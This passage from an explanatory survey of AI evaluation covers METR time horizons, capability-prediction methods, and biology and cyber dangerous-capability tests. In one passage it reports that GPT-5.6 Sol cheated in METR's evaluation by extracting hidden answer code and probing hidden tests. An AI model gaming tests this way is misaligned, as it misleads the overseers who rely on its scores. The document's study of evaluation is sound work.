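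METR fits its standard logistic curve assuming that a task's difficulty for a model rises in line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption using results for 26 models on 228 tasks. He found that difficulty for AI systems hardly changes between tasks of two and 30 minutes, but rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time outside that range. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Some of the doublings in METR's trend probably required less improvement than others.

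### Errors in the human times

METR's fit treats each task's length as known exactly. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but many tasks have only one successful human attempt or none.

These errors bias the horizon estimates rather than simply cancelling out. The tasks with the longest recorded times are partly those whose times were overestimated, an example of the same regression to the mean that makes a winning score fall on new tasks. A model that passes them gets credit for longer work than it did, so the errors tend to raise the 50% horizons of the best models. They lower 80% horizons, because a model that fails a hard task with too short a recorded time appears to have failed at easy work.

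METR tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours cut recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. The other correction, SIMEX, adds more random error to the human times, measures how the horizon changes, and extends the trend back to zero error. This gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on that figure because adding about as much error as the data already contain raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

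The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 show how far the choices can move one model's horizon.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Corrected for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors | 5 h 20 min |

METR says that reasonable choices generally give estimates inside the confidence interval, which is 5.3 to 66 hours for this model. Every row here is inside it, but the last is almost at the lower limit, and two other combinations METR tried are just below that limit.

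Some corrections raise the horizon. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) also counted failed human attempts. If a person gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that, and leaving the attempt out makes the task look too short. Including failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in task times as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

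Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the human times are all too long by the same factor, so are the horizons, and the ratios between them are still correct. Only errors that grow or shrink with task length can distort the trend. One likely source of such errors, which ErnestScribbler could not test, is that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. Another is researchers' estimates, which METR uses more often for long tasks. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

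### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

The December 2025 post *How to game the METR plot* objected that METR's 50% horizons for that year's best models depended on very few tasks. The horizons were between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. If a model passes seven of 14 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 27% to 73%.

In the post's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The subjects of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could raise a model's horizon by training it on similar contests and machine-learning problems. This would be training on the test task, which a developer can do unintentionally.

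The fitted curve also uses results on shorter and longer tasks, which makes the problem of having only 14 less severe, provided the curve has the right shape. One reader of the post re-estimated the horizons using mainly tasks of similar length and got somewhat wider intervals, with a similar trend.

The post also seems wrong to claim that the logistic curve itself produces the exponential trend. A METR employee replaced the curve with a straight line and still got exponential growth, explaining that the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time while models' scores rise at a steady rate. The post's author largely accepted this. The logarithmic spread does mean that a small gain in accuracy can become a large gain in hours. Another reader pointed out that GPT-5 scored about 70% on the original suite and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%, while the horizon doubled from 138 minutes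 to 289. If all tasks count equally, that five-point difference is only eight or nine of 170 tasks.

The METR author who wrote the January 2026 note agrees with much of the objection about small numbers. He says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. METR also tends to create tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two, which could bias the selection. But he argues that the long-run trend matters more than any one model's horizon. The longest tasks in the suite are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even large errors in individual horizons barely affect the trend's slope.

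That defence works for the trend since 2019. It is less convincing for recent growth, because the new suite alone changed the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. It also doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular model has reached a particular level.

### When a model nears the top of the suite

The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only five of them. No task is longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

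The curve gives a reliable 50% horizon only if the model fails enough tasks longer than that horizon. When a model passes most of the long tasks, its horizon depends on the few it fails, and a bootstrap sample that leaves those out puts the 50% point far beyond any task in the suite. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends much further above the estimate than below it. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the figure of 12 hours literally. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

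In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

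| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | – |

Counting an exploit as a success credits the model for finding a fault in the test, which is a different skill from the one the task should measure. Counting it as a failure avoids that error but may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting upper limit was 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

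METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR relied little on the time horizon for this conclusion and instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities.

### The November 2026 update

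METR published new evaluations on 20 November 2026 in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The updated time-horizon plot includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially.

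The longer tasks address the suite's shortage of long tasks, but they are also the hardest to time people on, so estimated task lengths could matter even more than before. METR also added more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that require judgement than on coding. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

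Adding such tasks changes the population of tasks that a horizon describes, and the change is larger than in the January update. A new model could get a shorter horizon on this suite than an older model got on the last one and still be more capable. To distinguish a change in the models from a change in the tasks, METR would need to run some of the same models on both suites.

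## Predicting success on tasks of a different kind

METR's curve can predict success on a task that no model has attempted, using only the time the task takes a person. Other methods use other facts about the task. Researchers can test these methods on three kinds of task, each harder to predict than the last: new items from benchmarks the system has already been tested on, items from a benchmark that is new to it, and real work. A method that predicts success well on one kind may do so poorly on the next.

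### An ability for each system and a difficulty for each item

Item response theory calculates the chance that system $s$ passes item $i$ from the gap between the system's ability $\theta_s$ and the item's difficulty $b_i$:

$$p_{si} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_s-b_i)}}$$

Here $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates weaker systems from stronger ones. The mixed model that NIST tried is a version of this equation with every $a_i$ set to 1 and easiness in place of difficulty.

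Suppose 30 systems have attempted 400 items, and the evaluator has used the results to estimate $a_i$ and $b_i$ for each item. A new system attempts 40 of the items, and the evaluator estimates from its passes and failures that its ability is 1. Its predicted chance of success on an untried item with a difficulty $b_i$ of 2 and an $a_i$ of 1.5 is $1/(1+e^{1.5})$, or 18%. If the difficulty were 0, the prediction would be 82%. The evaluator can make such predictions for all 360 remaining items without running the system on them.

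This works only because other systems have attempted those items. A new item has no estimated difficulty, so the evaluator has to average over the difficulties of the old items, which gives every new item the same prediction. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to most item-response methods and add that the fitted abilities and difficulties depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks were used in the fit. They mention one exception, the linear logistic test model, which calculates an item's difficulty from its features. METR's curve similarly bases difficulty on a single feature, the time a task takes a human.

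### Rating each task on several abilities

Zhou and colleagues describe a task by what it demands. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other people's beliefs, each with levels from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. Two of the rubrics cover features that make a task harder without requiring more skill. One rates how unusual the task is, which affects how likely it is that a model's training included something similar, and the other rates how much material the task contains. A further scale rates how hard the answer is to guess. A language model then applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks.

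A system's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers estimate success at level 3 of logical reasoning, for example, only from items that demand no more than level 3 on any other scale, to keep other demands from interfering. Comparing the resulting abilities with a task's demands gives a rough prediction. In their example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low.

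For their actual predictions, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, for each of 15 language models. Each forest used an item's demand ratings to predict whether the language model would succeed or fail. They compared the forests with two predictors that work from the question's text, a fine-tuned language model and a predictor based on word embeddings. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5, and so would predicting the system's average accuracy for every item.

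| Predictor | Held-out items | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The three methods look almost equally good on held-out items. But the embedding predictor did no better than chance on benchmarks it hadn't seen, so it had probably learned little more than which benchmarks are easy. The predictor based on demand ratings got worse by much less, and its predicted probabilities stayed fairly accurate, with an average error of about 1 point on held-out items and 4 points on held-out benchmarks.

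The averages don't show how much accuracy varied between kinds of model. On held-out benchmarks, the demand-based AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but between 0.68 and 0.73 for the six reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The figures for reasoning models are more relevant to today's leading systems. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to gaps in the range of demands that the 20 benchmarks cover and to having too few items hard enough for strong models to fail. They expect better coverage to make predictions on new benchmarks as accurate as those on held-out items, but they haven't shown this. They also didn't test the method on real work.

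### Matching profiles to workplace tasks

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, tried to extend demand profiles to jobs. They started with 18 new rubrics, dropped two on which the language models doing the rating disagreed, and merged the rest into eight dimensions. For each dimension $k$ that an item requires, the margin $m_k$ is the system's capability minus the item's demand. An item-response formula combines the margins of the $K$ required dimensions:

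$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} e^{-m_k}\right)$$

The intercept $\alpha$ is the same for all systems. The formula gives extra weight to the system's weakest point. Suppose an item requires two abilities, the system exceeds one demand by 3 and falls short of the other by 1, and $\alpha$ is zero. The formula gives a 42% chance of success, compared with 73% from averaging the two margins and 27% from counting only the weaker one.

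To check the method, the researchers simulated 20 systems with known capabilities and tried to recover those capabilities from the simulated results. The true and recovered values had an average correlation of 0.84. Because the same formula generated and analysed the data, the check shows that the calculation works, but not that real systems follow the formula.

They then profiled six AI systems on 19,535 benchmark items and asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its capabilities, weighted by the importance employees gave them. These weights don't measure how much of each ability the activity requires. Employees could say that planning accounts for 40% of what matters in scheduling whether scheduling requires a little planning ability or a lot. Prunty and colleagues therefore present the scores as comparisons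 between systems rather than chances of success, and they did not check them against results on actual work.

The scores also distinguish poorly between activities. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18, from coding to building rapport, because employees gave broadly similar weights to the same core abilities for nearly every activity. The paper also raises the deeper problem that employees describe what a task demands of a person, while an AI system may do it another way. For instance, a programmer needs planning and procedural memory, but a model may be able to do the same work by matching patterns.

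### One general factor

Several abilities would be unnecessary if systems differed in only one. Reynolds cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 language models and 12 tests, in which the scores all correlated positively and a single general factor explained much of the variation. In a factor model, the standardised score of system $s$ in domain $d$ is

$$z_{sd} = l_d\, g_s + u_{sd}$$

where $g_s$ is the system's general ability, $l_d$ is the domain's loading on it, and $u_{sd}$ is whatever is specific to that system in that domain. With a loading of 0.95, general ability explains $0.95^2$, or 90%, of the variance in a domain's scores. But the fit supplies loadings only for the domains in the battery. A new domain might have a loading of 0.3, in which case general ability would explain 9%.

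High loadings can also come from how developers have been improving their models. If every new model is larger and trained on more data than the last, all the scores rise together, whatever abilities they depend on. The pattern can break when developers change one ingredient. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis by Krakauer in which one component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks in 2023–2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived, while the second component rose from about 6% to about 36%. Krakauer acknowledges that four benchmarks are too few to establish a second ability, but the drop is large enough that the first figure is a poor basis for predictions about later systems.

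Even a loading of 1 would not show how well systems perform in the new domain. The best system on the battery would also be the best there, but every system might still fail nearly every task.

### Time horizons in nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used published results from nine benchmarks to compare the length of models' time horizons and how fast they were growing. In science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and software tasks, the best models had 50% horizons of 50 to somewhat over 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. In computer use, where a model operates websites and desktop programs, horizons were growing at a similar rate but were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR estimates that computer use is about two years behind those four domains. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with a doubling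 time of about 20 months.

A forecaster who knew only the software results would have been roughly right about how fast models improved at computer use, but would have greatly overestimated how well they did at it. For benchmarks that published only overall scores, METR assumed that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. On that assumption, a model with a 50% chance of completing a 100-minute software task would have a 2% to 4% chance of completing a computer-use task of the same length.

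The horizons are rough estimates. For several benchmarks, METR lacked proper measurements of how long the tasks take people, and the times for one set of mathematics problems came from a single researcher's attempts at 28 of them. In detailed results for competitive programming, success fell much faster with task length than METR had assumed for other benchmarks, so the rough method had overstated growth in the horizons. These errors are probably too small to explain a 40-fold gap, but they make the doubling times uncertain.

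Sometimes length doesn't predict difficulty at all. GPT-4o mini did about equally well on questions about long and short stretches of video, even when METR counted only the parts of the video needed to answer. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't significantly predict whether o1 could do it. Researchers therefore need to check whether a measure of difficulty that works in one domain also works in another.

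The similar growth rates may partly reflect which domains have benchmarks. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. It adds that people may create benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Almost no benchmarks cover management or nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

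A prediction can also fail within one domain if the test's scorer checks less than the job requires. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined this for software repairs. A pull request (PR) is a proposed code change that a project's maintainer can merge or reject. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

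Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR had them review changes written by people and used the acceptance rate for those to adjust the result for AI changes. For example, if maintainers had accepted 70% of the human changes and 35% of the AI changes that passed the tests, the adjusted acceptance rate would be 50%. daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a short summary of the study, lists poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the original problem among the reasons for rejection.

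Merge rates were also on average 24 points below the automatic scores, according to the summary. It is unclear whether to halve a newer system's score or subtract 24 points from it. If the system scores 80%, halving predicts that maintainers would merge 40% of its changes, while subtracting predicts 56%. The agents in the study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and there was weaker evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than automatic scores. The study had four reviewers and three projects, so the results may also depend a good deal on who did the reviewing.

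METR's study measures how often an agent's first attempt is good enough. This is a stricter standard than a human programmer usually has to meet, because a programmer would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again, and the agents couldn't. Some of the rejected changes might have become acceptable with feedback, so METR doesn't present the gap as a fixed limit on what the agents can do.

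### When two steps make a chain

Evidence that A predicts B and that B predicts C may not support the conclusion that A predicts C, as Reynolds's law-firm example showed. Suppose a benchmark score predicts how often a system's code passes a company's tests, and passing those tests predicts acceptance by the company's programmers. These two results may not support using the score to predict acceptance. Reynolds's paper on projectibility (whether a particular extension from observed cases to new ones is justified) gives conditions under which such a chain holds.

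Correlations give a simple illustration. If A, B and C are measured on the same systems, the correlation between A and C can be as low as

$$r_{AB}\,r_{BC} - \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}$$

If A correlates with B at 0.7 and B correlates with C at 0.7, which most researchers would consider strong, the correlation between A and C can still be as low as −0.02. This is because the part of B that A predicts may not be the part that matters for C. If both correlations are 0.9, the minimum is 0.62.

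Separate studies also may not share the same B. Reynolds requires the end of the first step to match the start of the second in five respects: the system or workflow under study, the population of cases, the operating conditions, the outcome, and the period. Where they differ, someone has to supply separate evidence to connect the two steps. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a product that has to search for the relevant law. The product could still overlook a controlling case in a fifth of its memos, because the first study didn't test searching and the second counted only invented citations.

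Reynolds cites a study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries to legal research tools from two major vendors. Vendors advertised such tools as free of hallucinations because they draw on real databases.

Two more conditions apply when the studies do match. The evaluator must carry the uncertainty and any shared data through the whole chain, since two studies that use the same items or related models are not independent. The assumptions behind each step must also remain compatible, including anything that changes the strength of an effect. If $B$ is the benchmark score, $D$ the state of a draft and $Z$ the final result after review, then

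$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d,\, B)\; P(D=d \mid B)$$

A study of review normally estimates $P(Z \mid D)$, averaged over systems. This can stand in for $P(Z \mid D, B)$ if the benchmark score $B$ adds no information about the final result $Z$ once the draft $D$ is known.

Reynolds describes a case where predicting success on a different kind of task fails, and hypothetical numbers show the size of the error. A low-scoring system makes mistakes in 40% of its drafts, mostly invented citations, and reviewers catch 98% of them. A high-scoring system makes mistakes in only 10%, mostly missing cases, and reviewers catch 58%. Over equal numbers of drafts from both systems, reviewers catch 90% of all mistakes. Applying that average to each system predicts mistakes in 4% of the first system's final memos and 1% of the second's. The true figures are 0.8% and 4.2%, so the higher-scoring system's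 final memos contain mistakes more often.

An evaluator might reply, with some support, that broad batteries predict well in practice, whether or not anyone can justify every step. Scores on different tests rise and fall together across hundreds of models, and demand ratings still helped predict results on benchmarks that were not used to train the predictor. Reynolds accepts that a score can predict a particular outcome without measuring any single ability. He also accepts that a chain of inferences can hold if someone tests each step, but he objects to assuming that it holds without those tests.

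Most of the evidence for the reply comes from predictions from one benchmark to another, and its support is much weaker for real work. Showing that benchmark scores predict defects in legal memos would require many systems, each with a benchmark score and a defect rate on the same requests. Running one system on 400 requests can't show this, because its benchmark score is the same for all 400. Agreement among tests isn't enough to show it either. Reynolds cites a study by Jung and colleagues in which language models' scores on human questionnaires about sexism and racism correlated with each other as theory predicts. But the models' ranking by those scores was roughly the reverse of their ranking by behaviour on matching tasks.

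It is often easier to test a product on a sample of the real task than to predict its performance from a benchmark score. In Reynolds's hypothetical example, a law firm that will accept defects in at most 3% of reviewed memos tests a product on 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods. It finds one defective memo in the first group, which puts the one-sided 95% upper limit on the defect rate at 2.35%, and 18 in the second. The firm could use the product for termination clauses without knowing whether the benchmark score was predictive, but it would have no grounds for using it on notice periods, even though both are questions of employment law.

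## From dangerous-capability tests to the harmful tasks they stand for

A law firm can test an AI product on a sample of its own requests, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities have to test a model on substitutes for real attacks and infer what it would contribute to real harm.

The inference from dangerous-capability tests to real-world harm draws on several kinds of evidence. Question tests measure whether a model can give the answers an expert would. Simulated tasks measure whether it can apply that knowledge, for instance in a practice network. Trials with people measure whether those who have the model do better than those who don't. Actual harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, what else they need and how good the defences are.

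In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it generally starts with quick automated tests. Worrying results trigger slower work by human experts and sometimes trials with people. This saves a lot of money, but if the automated tests miss a capability, AISI may never run the later tests that could have found it. AISI calls it an open scientific question how well results at one stage predict results at the next, and it advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. It also tries to match each test to the attacker it is worried about, so if that attacker is a beginner, the prompts should be ones a beginner would write.

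### Why a failure shows less than a success

A model that completes a task can do it under those conditions at least some of the time, unless it found the answer or exploited the scoring. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on capability. A failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, but the model may also have refused the task or been given a poor prompt, too few tools or too small a budget.

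Their main example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on 5% of the items about one class of flaw. When another team gave the same model a better scaffold, it succeeded on 71% of those items with one attempt per item, and on all of them with several attempts.

How much a failure shows depends on how good the test is at bringing out a capability. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a capability with probability $c$, and the test would reveal it, if it exists, with probability $d$. If models without the capability never pass, then after a failure

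$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{c\,(1-d)}{1-cd}$$

If $c = 50\%$, a failure lowers the probability to 33% when $d$ is 50%, and to about 5% when $d$ is 95%. A success raises it to 100% in both cases. Nobody knows $d$, so it is unclear how much a failure should lower the probability.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do. This is strictly true, because a better prompt might succeed however many others have failed, but a regulator rarely needs proof. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators only have to be better than attackers at drawing out the capability, and evaluators can have advantages such as access to fine-tuning or to a version of the model without safety training. They doubt that evaluators manage this in practice, and the advantage disappears if the developer publishes the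 model's weights or somebody steals them.

### Biology questions and work at the bench

Biology question tests give the most alarming scores. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with relevant PhDs scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook them on both sets during 2024, and by the end of 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than the biology experts, which puts its score near 61%. Models were also up to 90% better than experts at suggesting what had gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. They could find the component sequences for a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to complete the design.

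In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners do the physical work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together stand for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a well-equipped laboratory, but no protocols and no teacher. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

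The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| A typical new task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

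The interval in the first row is consistent with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The team had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models look more helpful when partial progress is counted. Participants with access to them finished the cell task about six days sooner and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The pooled estimate combines all five tasks and predicts the result for new participants on a new task of the same kind, much as generalised accuracy does for new items. Hong and colleagues take its upper limit as evidence against an effect larger than 2.6 times. That limit deserves some caution because five tasks give little information about how much tasks vary, and the team added the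 analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

The trial compared two groups of people and did not test the models' own answers, so it neither confirms nor refutes the high question scores. Even a model with excellent question scores helps a beginner only if she asks about the right thing, gets a correct answer, recognises that it is correct, carries it out by hand, and could not have found it just as easily online. The intervals include both no effect and a doubling, so the result is compatible with both useful and useless models.

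The participants' records show that about 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and heavier users were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This suggests that participants struggled because they lacked tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and doing.

But in the DNA task, the models also often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and found that incorrect advice was frequent, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This fits AISI's finding on plasmids. A model can beat experts on a set of questions and still get wrong the details an experiment depends on.

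Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial is a poor guide to current systems. Its participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Another trial would be needed to show whether better advice now makes beginners more successful, but no randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

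A newer test, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), is closer to laboratory work than question tests are. It took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, removed what the scientists had decided, and asked AI agents to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria (95% interval 34 to 48) and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had knowledge they weren't using. A question test can't detect this problem, because the question already indicates which knowledge the model needs.

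The 41% is not an estimate of how often agents choose well in ordinary laboratory work, because Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model passed too easily. They also based their criteria on what the laboratory did, which may not have been the only good choice.

### Short cyber tasks and a 32-step attack

In cybersecurity, evaluators can simulate much more of the harmful task. AISI uses two kinds of test. Its narrow tasks each ask the model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. The best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. (An earlier AISI paper put it at 14.)

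In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level narrow tasks. It was also the first model to complete the range The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten runs, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. In May, a later version of the model completed the range in six of ten runs. With so few runs, two equally good versions would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. But the later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs, which the earlier version had never done.

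The 73% is a success rate on narrow tasks and the 30% is a success rate on full runs of a 32-step attack, so the difference between them does not measure a fall from easy conditions to realistic ones. If each step had an independent chance $p$ of success, a full run would succeed with probability $p^{32}$. A 30% success rate then implies a $p$ of about 96.3%. This is far above 73%, presumably because most steps are easier than an expert-level task and the model can try again. If $p$ rose to 98.4%, the success rate would be 60%. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, but the calculation shows how a small improvement at each step can double the success rate on a long attack.

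Counting steps can overstate how much of the work an AI has completed. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps covered only about six of the estimated 14 hours of expert work (43%).

The two kinds of test can also rank the same model differently. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes AISI's comparison of open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. On narrow tasks, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model. The best open models were about four months behind on narrow tasks and seven on the ranges. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker because it comes from fewer scenarios. AISI also can't tell whether a model that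 fails on the ranges lacks cyber skills or loses track of a long plan.

### How the computing budget changes the result

An agent uses tokens for everything it reads and writes, and evaluators usually cap the total to control costs. This cap can affect results as much as the choice of model. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increases the best models' 80% time horizon on the narrow tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones with a cap below 30 million tokens.

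A low token cap affects long tasks most, because the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person. The cap therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first, and these tend to be closest to real attacks. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a larger budget, so a fixed cap can hide more capability with each generation.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports joint work with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each ran its own private tasks with unusually large token budgets, and both found that recent models kept improving as the budget grew. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

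AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of tokens raises the success rate by the same amount, it adds 5.4 points. If the threshold for a safeguard were 20%, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would measure about 17% and report that the model was below the threshold. A determined attacker could easily afford the extra tokens, since AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average.

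The size of the effect depends on the subject and on what feedback the model gets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt at a task. In one condition, the software told the model whether each answer was right. The cyber tests always worked this way, which seems fair because an intruder normally finds out whether an attack has worked, but someone growing cells may wait days for a result. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. The large gains in cybersecurity may therefore not carry over to biology.

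### New models above the fitted trend

AISI also uses its narrow tasks to estimate how fast models are improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above both trends.

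Leaving out any one of the earlier models would have changed the 4.7-month figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. So the trend did not depend on a single model, but this kind of check does not test whether the next model will follow it.

AISI can't tell how far above the trend the new models are, because its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview passed all of them every time, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens. This low cap understates what models can do, but AISI keeps it because without it models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third.

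Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pooled about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Because the benchmarks include AISI's own narrow tasks and ranges, this result is not independent of AISI's and is only a partial check on it.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

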